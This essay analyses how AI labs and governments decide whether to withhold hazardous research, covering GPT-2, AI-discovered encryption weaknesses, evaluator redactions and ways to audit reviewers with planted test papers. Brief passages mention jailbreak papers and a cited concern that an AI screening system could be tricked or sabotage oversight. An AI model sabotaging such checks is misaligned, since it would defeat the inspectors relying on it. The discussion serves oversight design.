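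In 2024 Google had moved some of its responsible AI teams in the opposite direction, into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* said this was "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". These may not have been the same people, but by that reasoning, moving a team away from the models has a disadvantage. The fears reported in 2026 were about risks in new models, not papers. But if team members also advise on publication, their managers now have a stronger interest in how governments see the company.

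### Contracts that restrict criticism

Outsiders know about these disputes mainly because employees talked to reporters, which some had promised not to do. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that DeepMind contracts contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred employees from criticising the company even after they left. According to the A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, staff had begun petitioning managers to remove it. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that two employees described an internal discussion among dozens of colleagues, some of whom compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*.

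Google told the Post that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It had also begun to leave the clause out of new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One anonymous employee replied that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". A researcher deciding whether to speak to a journalist might reasonably want more assurance than a statement of Google's plans.

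At least one participant, the DeepMind research engineer Sofia Liguori, has spoken openly. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) profiles Liguori, who helped force the company to change its position on former staff. She objected to Google's cloud computing contract with Israel, so her case is evidence about employees' freedom to criticise the company, not about blocked papers.

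The clause could indirectly affect which papers DeepMind publishes. If authors keep quiet about wrongful blocks even after they leave, reviewers risk less blame for blocking too much. In the earlier example of a reviewer who overblocks, if people noticed 1% of wrongful blocks instead of 2%, the blocking threshold would fall from 0.2% to 0.1%.

Such contracts also give honest sources a reason to stay anonymous, so anonymity alone should not count heavily against them. Their accounts have other weaknesses. Researchers need publications for their careers, and one told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer". People who are content with the review process have little reason to call a reporter. An author may also not know why a paper was blocked, and may find it easier to believe that managers feared embarrassment than that the paper was dangerous or poor.

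Readers also cannot tell whether seven scientists saw seven separate decisions or had all heard about the same one. The many articles about DeepMind's embargo add no independent evidence because they repeat a single Financial Times investigation. Company statements deserve similar caution, since a company that blocks papers to protect its image would have the same motive when answering a reporter's questions about them. The Reuters report on Google is the strongest of these accounts because its reporters could check some of what employees told them against drafts and published papers. Outside evaluators who are allowed to publish under their own names could supply better evidence, depending on how much the company can remove from their reports.

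## Hazard decisions in AI research: signs of overblocking and of rubber-stamping

AI companies have sometimes withheld work, citing danger to the public. The best-known early case is OpenAI's 2019 text generator, GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. It published a paper and a small version of the program, then released larger versions in stages. The full model came out eight months after the paper, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure". "Responsible disclosure" is a term from computer security, where people who find a software flaw usually warn its maker before they tell the public.

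### GPT-2 and its critics

If someone had flooded a shopping site with fake reviews, the site's owners could hardly have told which program wrote them, so it would have been difficult to blame OpenAI for a missed hazard. The block, however, was public, and other researchers knew exactly what OpenAI was withholding. Models of a reviewer who fears blame predict pressure to release in such a case.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe how two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such programs were not dangerous. When his team later published one in full, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that the danger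 was a reason for openness, because researchers needed the programs to develop defences.

The two sides' practices differed less than their arguments. A University of Washington team defended openness when it published Grover, a program designed to write disinformation, but for several months the team gave the larger version only to researchers who asked by email.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is some evidence that the delay was needless, but not proof, because only the smaller versions had been available to misuse. The Brown replication, by two computer science students, is better evidence that the delay achieved little. However, Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. That group may include petty fraudsters even if it excludes the two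 students.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that withholding is pointless because somebody else will soon publish. If every laboratory reasons this way, they all publish. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. A reviewer who follows this advice has a stronger reason to refuse than a journal editor who expects a rival to print the paper anyway.

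OpenAI may have been too cautious in withholding the full GPT-2 model, but it announced the decision and released the model within a year. Critics could also test the decision by building the model themselves.

### What other researchers would accept

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, began requiring authors to describe the possible effects of their work on society. Ethics advisers reviewed some of the more than 9,000 submissions, and the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

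As with biology journals, such a low rate makes widespread overblocking unlikely but does not show how many hazards the reviewers missed. Authors wrote the statements and had little reason to draw attention to a serious danger. "Ethical grounds" can also include problems other than information hazards, such as using people's photographs without their consent. AI researchers often post papers online before a conference accepts them, so a rejection may withhold the conference's endorsement but leave the information public.

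In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers what they thought of pre-publication review. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or another leading conference, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% agreed that institutions should practise such review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Support was higher among those who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority.

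The question defined pre-publication review as a strong norm or policy of having serious discussions about the ethics of publishing. A researcher could support that and still object to giving reviewers the power to refuse papers. The 59% is therefore a better measure of support for discussing hazards than of support for blocking papers.

Although 84% of researchers thought authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought the same about the trained model. OpenAI had withheld trained models, the part researchers were least likely to insist on. A reviewer who held back a paper's central idea could expect much more anger. Fear of complaints may therefore lead reviewers to withhold files and release ideas, even when the ideas are more dangerous.

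### Withholding attacks on encryption

In the second half of 2026, AI companies made several decisions about a more serious hazard. Their models were finding new ways to attack encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages, bank transfers and passwords private.

Anthropic published some of these discoveries. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

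On 16 November Anthropic sent outside cryptographers its results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. It published the results on 30 November, and the cryptographers released their own analysis the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, against the current standards, the new attack needed vastly more computation than the best attacks already known.

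The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December were different, because they affected cryptography people relied on. Besides withholding their methods, the companies restricted access to the findings and did not disclose the exact dates of discovery. They had consulted the US government closely about what to disclose and when.

Anthropic's three decisions are consistent with concern about harm. It withheld the attacks that threatened anything in use and published the rest. If it had feared only headlines about AI breaking encryption, it would have had reason to withhold them all.

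Withholding the methods also harmed the public less than usual, because people who run vulnerable systems can switch to the newer standards without knowing how the attacks work. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government systems and spies on foreign ones, urged an immediate switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If the warning alone provides four-fifths of the benefit of full publication, wrongly blocking the methods in the earlier example would lose 1 unit instead of 5, and the right blocking threshold would fall from 4.8% to 1%.

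But outsiders must take the warning largely on trust. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that he had received a briefing but could not give all the details. He advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography could be at risk. These methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments. His advice helps defenders decide what to replace first, but it gives attackers an idea of where to look.

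Secrecy can cause alarm as well. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) recounts how rumours of a devastating breakthrough spread while the outside cryptographers were still studying the lattice results. A new website that listed their names and promised a statement made the speculation worse. Knodel still supports waiting for expert review, and blames the excitement on people who commented before the facts were out.

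### The request to stop the research

The US government also wanted to limit the research itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they might with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China could steal the work.

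Accounts of what happened next differ. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all three companies complied. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused in October and that Google and OpenAI followed in November, but also dates the order to about the beginning of December. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement.

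A pause goes further than withholding a paper. A company can show a withheld paper to an outside expert or publish it later, but it can do neither with research that nobody has carried out. The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser makes a similar distinction. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing discovery itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical results will stay inside one country or a few companies.

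Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's future. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her essay in their statement, have an interest in continuing their research. But her argument does not depend on those interests. If another laboratory would find the same weaknesses within months, a pause keeps the knowledge from attackers only briefly and gives defenders less time to prepare. If nobody else is close, a pause may protect the public for years.

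The NSA would have an incentive to overblock. It would face severe blame if a foreign government stole a working attack from an American company, but much less if a pause delayed the discovery of a weakness that defenders needed to know about, since nobody could say when the companies would otherwise have found it.

The agency may also benefit from secrecy, because an undisclosed weakness could help it read foreign messages. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert whom Wheatley quotes, said outsiders never know whether the NSA's "sword or the shield" is in charge. But VandeHei reports some evidence against this motive here. The agency warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected, which would be a strange choice for officials who wanted people to keep using weak encryption.

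The people who could complain about the pause had little power over the NSA, much like former intelligence officers who object to cuts in their books. One source said Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated and worried that Chinese laboratories would catch up. Some experts thought the best Chinese models were only about 90 days behind. Yet the NSA was considering stricter rules that would require researchers to have government security clearances and let the agency see new code-breaking discoveries first. Critics said foreign employees might then be unable to continue research they had started.

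If a foreign laboratory published the same weaknesses within weeks, that would suggest the pause wasn't worthwhile, because it would have gained very little time.

VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models under a mostly secret review process. He considers the government's work on encryption sensible and proactive, but outsiders can't tell whether its decisions about models were sensible too, because few people know which models officials stopped or why.

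### Who can cut an evaluator's report

AI companies also review what outsiders write about them. They let independent evaluators test their models for dangerous abilities, and those evaluators want to publish what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

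In private, both companies were asking for significant control over those publications, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies were worried about trade secrets, especially if evaluators working inside one company later went to a competitor. Another source told Reuters that the information a company wants to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, details of how a misuse filter works could be valuable to competitors and criminals, but could also be the best evidence that the filter is inadequate.

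Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports from new firms still learning how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

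The companies then announced terms that gave evaluators more freedom than Reuters' sources had described. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said it had given six employees of the nonprofit METR access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

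Reuters published its article two days before Anthropic's announcement, but its sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already progressed by 8 October. The article therefore cannot have caused the first change, although reporters' questions might have contributed to it. The earlier demands may also have been ordinary bargaining positions.

An evaluator can expose a wrongful block more easily than an employee can, because it knows what the company removed and publishes under its own name. If it can tell readers about large cuts, the company risks criticism for making them, which should reduce overblocking.

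Evaluators still have a reason not to complain, since the companies choose who evaluates them and could choose somebody else next time. A delay may also do more damage than a redaction, because a warning about a dangerous model is most useful before the company releases it. Evaluators are in a much stronger position if they can refuse a requested delay without losing access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

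In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe.

The researchers dispute this. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company told Korbak that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up about the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI denies retaliating against them and told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety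 concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what rules they had agreed to. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to punish careless handling of secrets, some of which could help attackers. It also has a reason to describe the dismissals in a way that does not alarm its staff, and the researchers have a reason to defend their conduct.

The dismissals could discourage employees from sharing information with evaluators even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. An employee who tells an evaluator too much may lose their job, but one who says too little will probably face no penalty, because the evaluator does not know what is missing. Suppose an employee sends an evaluator 50 messages a year and thinks each has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to dismissal. The employee would then see a yearly risk of about 5%, which is enough to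 make many people send fewer messages or have a lawyer check each one.

Clear rules would reduce that fear. If staff knew which information the three had shared and why it was forbidden, they could avoid the same mistake and keep sharing everything else. Otherwise, they may avoid sharing anything similar. OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators could also help by creating an official route for information, leaving individual employees with fewer risky decisions.

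Curi describes top AI scientists as so scarce that they have enormous leverage over their employers, and many still criticise company policy openly. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. But criticising a policy in public differs from giving an outsider confidential information, and a famous scientist can find another job more easily than a junior one. The dismissals probably increased the risk of sharing most for employees who have little leverage and handle a lot of sensitive material, though nobody has measured the effect.

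### Conditions that favour each error

These cases suggest that the same company could overblock some research and rubber-stamp the rest. Much depends on how easily people could trace a harm to a paper and how much trouble its authors could cause if the reviewer refused it.

The table applies the earlier threshold formula to a reviewer who cares only about blame. A missed hazard still does 100 units of harm, and a wrongful block loses 5. People notice half of missed hazards when the harm is traceable and one in 1,000 when it is diffuse. They notice 2% of wrongful blocks when the authors are junior and 90% when the authors are powerful. Society's threshold is 4.8% in every case.

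| | Junior authors | Powerful authors |
|---|---|---|
| **Traceable harm** | Block above 0.2% | Block above 8.3% |
| **Diffuse harm** | Block above 50% | Block above 98% |

With these numbers, traceability matters more than the authors' power. A reviewer is too quick to block a junior researcher's paper if its misuse would be easy to trace, but approves the same researcher's paper on a diffuse hazard unless it is more likely than not to cause serious harm. Complaints from powerful authors raise the blocking threshold for traceable hazards from 0.2% to 8.3%, which is slightly too lenient but much closer to the right level.

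GPT-2 and the encryption research broadly fit this pattern. Fake reviews written with GPT-2 would have been hard to trace, critics were vocal, and OpenAI released the model within a year. In the encryption case, a broken banking system would attract an immediate investigation, and the companies kept their methods secret despite their researchers' frustration. But concern for the public would also make a reviewer more cautious about encryption than about fake reviews, so one cannot conclude from these two cases that blame made the difference.

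A reviewer with no deadline can leave a difficult paper undecided, which avoids the risk of missing a hazard and may never look like a refusal. Junior authors are especially vulnerable to these delays because they may not want to pester a senior colleague.

A launch date has the opposite effect when a company wants to publish a paper alongside a new product, because an objection then threatens the launch as well as the paper, and managers will notice it at once. The pressure may be greater when the company is preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince investors they are growing fast while assuring governments their models are safe. OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. As with GPT-2, a staged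 release let the company avoid choosing between full release and refusal.

The reviewer's manager can also influence decisions. Suppose the reviewer of the jailbreak paper reports to the head of research, whose success depends on publishing impressive work. Refusing the paper would disappoint its authors and the person who decides the reviewer's promotion. Leaver's model predicts that a reviewer who is unsure of their judgement will then approve too much. A reviewer who reports to a security chief may instead refuse too much, because that manager is more likely to be blamed for a leak than for an unpublished paper.

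### Screening papers with AI

An organisation might hope to avoid these pressures by having an AI system screen its research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers this as one way to enforce an international ban on certain kinds of AI research. The system would read an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and flag anything that might break the rules. It could report its conclusion to inspectors without showing them the organisation's secrets. Scher warns that inspectors would need to know that the right check happened every time, and that the system was competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the process.

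A system trained on past decisions could also inherit the reviewers' bias, though this is an inference from how such systems learn, not a finding from a study of hazard review. Suppose an office reviewed 1,000 papers, ten of them hazardous, and refused nine of the hazardous papers and 99 harmless ones. A system that copied these decisions perfectly would refuse 99 harmless papers in every similar batch. If the office tested it against those same decisions, the system would appear to be 100% accurate. A system trained on a careless office's decisions would likewise learn to approve hazardous papers.

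Corrections might make the bias worse. If criminals misuse a paper that the office approved, staff can change its label to "hazardous" and retrain the system. They will rarely learn that a blocked paper was harmless, so they will seldom make the opposite correction. Each round of retraining could make the system stricter, even if nobody intended that.

Human reviewers may not correct an AI system that flags too many papers. If a reviewer approves a flagged paper and somebody later misuses it, investigators will find a record of the ignored warning. A reviewer who follows the system and blocks a harmless paper can say that the system recommended it. The people who choose the system's training data, set its threshold and decide whether to overrule it still have careers to protect.

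## How to audit hazard reviewers

An auditor can learn little about missed hazards from a lab's ordinary records, because nobody knows which of the approved papers were dangerous. The auditor can instead run a seeded test, sending invented submissions with a known right answer through the ordinary review. The best-documented example comes from research ethics boards, which decide whether studies on human volunteers may go ahead. Like hazard reviewers, they judge risks from documents before anything has gone wrong.

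### An invented gel and three ethics boards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, ran the test in 2008 and reported it in March 2009 (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). Its investigators invented a company, a researcher and a gel to help women heal after surgery. They forged the researcher's CV and medical licence and gave a mailbox as the company's address. The gel matched several of the FDA's examples of high-risk devices, and the study plan mentioned animal tests that nobody had done.

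According to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), someone other than the surgeon would pour a litre of gel into the patient's abdomen while the surgeon was out of the room. The plan specified only 2.5% of the gel's contents.

GAO sent the plan to three commercial boards. One of them, Coast IRB, approved it 7–0 and described the gel in its minutes as "probably very safe". It asked only for minor edits, such as simpler language in the consent form. GAO had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale, and the board accepted this as a reason to skip a risk assessment. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have shown that the claim was false. According to the subcommittee's chairman, the head of the board voted without reading the whole plan.

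The other two boards found the study unacceptable. One asked for the results of the animal tests, and an employee later called the plan "awful" and "junk". A member of the second called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The two boards' questions were so thorough that GAO's investigators could not answer them and withdrew. These boards stopped the study because they noticed missing evidence, but none of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence.

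Coast had not checked that the company was real. When congressional staff wrote to Coast months later, its employees took only three or four hours to find out that the company did not exist. Coast also had a commercial reason to please researchers, and had sent GAO a coupon for a free review with the slogan "Coast through your next study". GAO also advertised a fake board of its own, whose president was a three-legged dog. A real company, attracted by the low price and quick turnaround, sent the board a study involving surgery. Authors at an AI company could shop around in the same way if they could choose their own hazard reviewer.

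Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, had a point when he complained that GAO should have tested 40 or 50 boards. Even if GAO had picked its three boards at random, one failure would be compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. But it picked boards that asked for less paperwork at the start. The test is good evidence about Coast's review of this study but very weak evidence about ethics boards in general.

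Dueber also disputed that approving the plan was a mistake. He produced an expert report, written the day before the hearing, that found no scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the planned dose. GAO had not checked the medical dangers that the other boards described. But approving the plan as written was still a mistake, because nobody could judge the gel safe without knowing what most of it was. Test papers for hazard reviewers should likewise have a correct answer that experts can work out from the submission. If the answer depends on a disputed forecast of misuse, the test cannot show whether a reviewer was right.

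### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose an auditor plants 20 hazardous papers and the reviewers catch all 20. If they normally miss a share x of such papers, their chance of catching all 20 is (1 − x)^20, which is 5% when x is 14%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 14%. If the reviewers miss one of the 20, the limit rises to 22%.

When reviewers catch every planted paper, the upper limit on their miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted papers. Getting that limit down to 5% takes about 60 papers, and 1% takes about 300. Few labs could write that many in a year, but they can combine results over several years if the reviewers and procedures stay much the same.

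A reviewer who refuses every paper would catch 20 out of 20 planted hazards. The auditor therefore has to plant harmless papers too, including some with alarming titles, and count how many the reviewers refuse. The results apply only to hazards about as hard to spot as the planted ones, so a paper with an obviously hazardous title, such as "A cheap method for attacking banks", tests very little.

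Reviewers also should not know which papers are tests. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that forensic analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested. A 1977 study sent forensic laboratories both declared and disguised tests, and found that analysts made more false positive and false negative errors on the disguised ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites that study and describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center has made disguised tests routine.

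Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, Houston's analysts completed 901 planted cases and recognised 51 of them as tests. Sometimes the handwriting on a form gave the test away because it was too neat for a police officer's, so the staff who prepared the tests began writing with the wrong hand. One examiner recognised a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. Analysts who spot a test get a coffee-shop gift card, and those who mistake a real case for a test pay a dollar. The centre uses the analysts' explanations of what made them suspicious to make later tests harder to recognise.

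Houston judged all 901 results satisfactory, which would put the error rate below about 0.3% if every test had been difficult and well disguised. But "satisfactory" sometimes meant only that an analyst had followed the right steps, for instance when no fingerprint appeared. The test-makers also made mistakes. They contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs when the answer key listed only one. An auditor who plants papers should expect that the reviewer will sometimes be right and the answer key wrong.

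### The cost and danger of test papers

Planting tests takes a lot of work. Houston aims for 5% of each section's monthly cases, and Hundl and colleagues think such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. A convincing fake research paper takes longer to prepare than most of their samples, and the time a reviewer spends on it delays real authors. GAO did not use its fake study to apply for federal research money, partly because the application might have displaced a real one.

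Deception can also damage trust. In a press release carried by Applied Clinical Trials, *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009), Coast said that it spent over $100,000 defending itself and had to lay off at least five people. It also said that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm, but even if that is accurate, it still approved an unidentified liquid in the sting.

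A lab can avoid much of this resentment by telling reviewers in advance that some papers will be tests, without saying which. It also needs researchers willing to be named as the authors of those papers, since reviewers would notice an unfamiliar name. The Houston centre has a similar arrangement with police officers, who let it submit requests in their names and hear about each test only afterwards, so that they don't give it away.

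The consequences of failing a test also affect how reviewers behave. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reports that Coast lost several large customers and shut down, which could have affected about 300 studies and 3,000 investigators. If a hazard reviewer could lose a job for missing one test paper but faced no penalty for a needless refusal, the audit would create the blame asymmetry it was meant to detect, and reviewers would start refusing anything that looked like a test. A safer audit would score both kinds of error, weight them by the harm they do, and use the first year's results to correct the office's procedures without penalising anyone.

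A realistic dangerous paper is itself an information hazard. GAO never had to mix its gel, but a working attack on a bank's software is dangerous as soon as somebody writes it down. Auditors can more safely adapt a jailbreak that developers have already fixed, or describe a plausible method that contains a false step. A good reviewer might notice the false step and approve the paper because the method would fail, so the auditor should read the reviewer's reasons before counting the approval as a miss. Somebody outside the review team must also be ready to stop an approved test paper from going online.

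### Finding wrongful blocks

Harmless test papers measure how reviewers treat invented work. To find out how many real papers reviewers wrongly block, a lab can have other reviewers judge some real papers again without seeing the original decisions.

In Houston, a second firearms examiner studies the same bullets without seeing the first examiner's notes. In eight of 40 cases the two initially reached different conclusions, and they settled all eight by discussion. Hazard reviews can be checked the same way. The sample should include approved papers as well as refused ones, because a second reviewer who receives only refused papers already knows what the first reviewer decided. The second reviewer should also get the original draft before the lab announces its decision, because after that an internet search would show which papers the lab had approved.

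When the two reviewers disagree, a panel has to decide who was right. If they talked it over themselves, as Houston's examiners do, the more senior or more anxious one could prevail.

Appeals can correct individual mistakes. But as the secrecy cases showed, their success rate is a poor measure of how often reviewers are wrong, because authors choose which decisions to contest. An auditor could avoid this problem by appealing a random sample of refusals on the authors' behalf. The sample would include cases like that of the junior researcher who didn't want to argue with a senior colleague.

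A lab should also recheck each blocked paper after a set time. If it withheld the jailbreak paper in January and the three competitors had fixed their chatbots by July, it should probably release the paper. As with declassified documents, the later release would not show that the original decision was wrong. Whoever rechecks the paper therefore has to judge separately whether the block was right given what the lab knew in January and whether it is still right.

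If another group publishes a finding that the lab has blocked and no harm follows, that is only weak evidence that the block was needless. With the earlier figures, refusal is right whenever the chance of harm exceeds 4.8%. Suppose a lab finds that others have published 12 of its blocked results, with no known misuse. The true rate of misuse for such papers could still be as high as 22%. The lab would need 62 harmless publications in a row to show with 95% confidence that the average risk was below 4.8%.

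Even then, some misuse might have gone unnoticed. Other labs may also have withheld their most dangerous results, leaving only the milder ones for comparison. But a single harmful publication could show that a block everyone had resented was right. Checking what others publish is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and gives blocked authors some of the evidence they otherwise lack.

### When reviewers disagree

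A second review also shows how much a decision depends on who makes it. The organisers of NeurIPS, the AI conference, have measured this twice by giving the same papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence revisit the 2014 experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

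Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger experiment from 2021. The organisers gave a random 10% of submissions to two committees, neither of which knew that the other had the same paper. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%, so their judgement removed only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance.

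Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, which is closer to hazard review. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If all 882 papers were eligible, the committees agreed on about 96% of them, nearly all of which neither committee had flagged. Chance alone would have produced 95% agreement, so the committees disagreed only about 11% less often than chance would predict. It would therefore be very misleading for an auditor to report "96% agreement" on rare hazards.

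Some disagreement is harmless. When the organisers asked committee leaders about papers on which the committees had split, the leaders called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. But in some cases one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The panel that settles disagreements needs to separate these oversights from close calls.

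Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. If both refuse every paper with "jailbreak" in the title, they will agree perfectly and block a lot of useful work. Reviewers who have the same manager and fear the same bad publicity may also share a bias, which comparing their decisions will not reveal. At least some second reviewers should therefore come from outside the organisation.

In the 2021 experiment, some authors put more effort into answering the committee that had given them better scores, and in 50 cases they replied only to that committee. A lab could easily repeat this flaw in a hazard audit. Both reviewers should receive the same written answers from the authors, or the audit will partly measure which reviewer got the better explanation.

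### A protocol for signed restrictions

Audits work better when reviewers leave a clear record. Navaie's 2026 proposal for AI safety research sets out what that record should contain and who should be responsible for it:

1. **A mixed committee decides.** It includes an outside expert, whom a company may replace with its own safety team when the knowledge is proprietary, but not for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk. Claims used to justify deploying a system need a standing body that keeps minutes.
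2. **The committee fills in a five-part template.** It states who could misuse the work and how, how likely and how bad that would be, whether cuts or limited access would help, how much the lab will release, and when somebody will look at the decision again. If any part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction.
3. **The lab makes a public log entry.** This gives the type of material withheld and the level of access, but not the dangerous content.
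4. **Anyone can appeal.** They can challenge the restriction, the choice of committee members, or a restriction that has outlived its review date. At least half of the new panel must be people who took no part in the original decision.
5. **The members sign.** Their names appear in the publication as well as the log.

The rule about missing parts is a good way to counter overblocking because it puts the burden on the people who want secrecy. But the template has no place for what the public loses if the lab withholds the paper. Without an estimate of that loss, nobody can tell whether a 1% chance of harm is high enough to justify a block. The Meselson Center's form covers lost benefits, and Navaie's template should too.

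Navaie expects named members to reason more carefully because critics will know whom to challenge. Whether naming also makes them more cautious depends on which of their errors it exposes. The earlier reviewer, who cares only about blame, blocks above a 0.2% chance of harm because people notice half of missed hazards but only 2% of wrongful blocks. If the log leads people to notice 10% of wrongful blocks, the reviewer's threshold rises to 1.0%, closer to the right level of 4.8%. If the entries are too brief for outsiders to judge the blocks, but naming leads people to blame the reviewer for 90% of missed hazards, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

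Another problem is that the protocol begins only when somebody proposes a restriction. A reviewer who releases a paper in full signs nothing, so a lazy or frightened reviewer could release it just to avoid the paperwork. Requiring a signature and a short reason for either decision would remove that incentive and give an auditor a record to examine when an approval turns out badly.

The log can be dangerous too. An attacker who reads that a lab has withheld a way to break a widely used cipher learns that one exists, and the signatures identify people worth hacking or bribing. A lab could publish entries in quarterly batches with broad categories, and show the full log to an outside auditor. Vaguer entries would, however, give outsiders less to appeal against. The lab could also publish a hash of the full log, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file does, so that nobody could secretly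 rewrite it. Navaie recommends hashes for research files, and they would work equally well here.

Navaie describes the code of research practice, which includes this protocol, as a proposal rather than a validated intervention. A small trial scored eight published papers against the code's main principles, and two people who scored the same three papers mostly agreed. Their agreement suggests the scoring is workable, but the trial did not test whether committees using the template make better decisions about hazards.

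### Changing what reviewers answer for

A lab could also judge its reviewers on their reasoning instead of their results, an approach the accountability experiments mostly support. A fluent justification can disguise a bad decision more easily than numbers can. If reviewers record the chance of harm, its size and the loss from blocking before they decide, an auditor can work out the threshold they actually use. For example, a reviewer who estimates a 1% chance of a harm of size 100, and a loss of 5 from blocking, has to explain refusing the paper, because the expected harm is only 1. Reviewers may inflate the chance to fit their decision, so the auditor should compare it with the estimate of a second reviewer who does not know the outcome.

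Recording hazard and reputational reasons for cuts separately is probably the easiest useful reform. The hazard reviewer signs only for danger to the public, and a named manager signs for any cut that protects the company from embarrassment, lawsuits or competitors. A company could still block an unflattering evaluation of its chatbot, but it couldn't call that a safety decision unless somebody signed a false reason. An auditor can test the separation by writing two versions of a harmless test paper, one about the company's own product and one about a competitor's, and sending them to different reviewers. If reviewers repeatedly find hazards only in the version about their employer, they are protecting its image.

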